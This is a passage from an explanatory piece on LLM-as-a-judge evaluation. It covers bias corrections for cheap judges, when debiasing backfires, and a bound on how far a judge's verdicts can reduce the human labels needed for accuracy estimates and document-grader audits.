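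*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly deals with this by allowing different error rates for different groups of items. For example, an operator could label manuals and sellers' pages separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not hold equally well for both models being compared.

Some corrections try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long texts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses 40 labelled examples to decide whether to correct a cheap judge that ranks texts. The labels cost $0.14, and with them the cheap judge was 1.8 times cheaper than a frontier judge for one set of texts and 10 times cheaper for ten sets. But the correction can backfire when the judge's preference tracks quality. If longer pages are more useful, for example, marking them down for length will remove good documents.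 In the study's baseline simulation, the correction did more harm than good once the correlation between the preferred feature and quality passed 0.5. With small sets of 15 texts, the limit was 0.22.

All the methods that use error rates correct an average. They can show that about 30% of the search results are useful, but not which passed documents are false passes.

### Why more verdicts can't replace human labels

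Since the grader's verdicts are nearly free, an operator might hope that a million of them could replace most human labels. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit on this saving for anyone estimating a model's accuracy from a few human labels and many verdicts by a judge. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the judge can make each human label worth at most

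1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels. They then proved that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with humans no more often than the evaluated model is right, provided that the agreement is at least 50%. The factor is then at most two, so someone who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500.

For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge correctly grades 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The judge agrees with humans 90% of the time, but *ρ*² is only about 0.39, so each human label is worth at most 1.64 labels. A judge that approved 90% of the answers at random would agree with humans 82% of the time and get the model's average score right, but it would save no labels because its verdicts would be uncorrelated with theirs.

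In experiments with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was also below two when GPT-4 judged chatbots on MT-Bench. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

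The theorem compares a judge with the model it evaluates, whereas a document grader evaluates documents the writer didn't produce. The filter also saves mainly by reducing the number of tokens the writer has to read, which requires no new human labels for each question. The result therefore doesn't imply that a small grader is useless to a larger writer. The theorem would apply more directly if a developer used the same small model to score the writer's answers.

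The formula with *ρ* still applies to audits. For the example grader, *ρ*² is about 0.30, so the factor is 1.43. However many documents the grader reads, combining its grades with 200 human labels gives at most the precision of about 287 human labels. This reduces the margin of the combined estimate in the table from 6.4 points to 5.3. An operator who wants a margin of 2.5 points would still need people to label about 900 documents.
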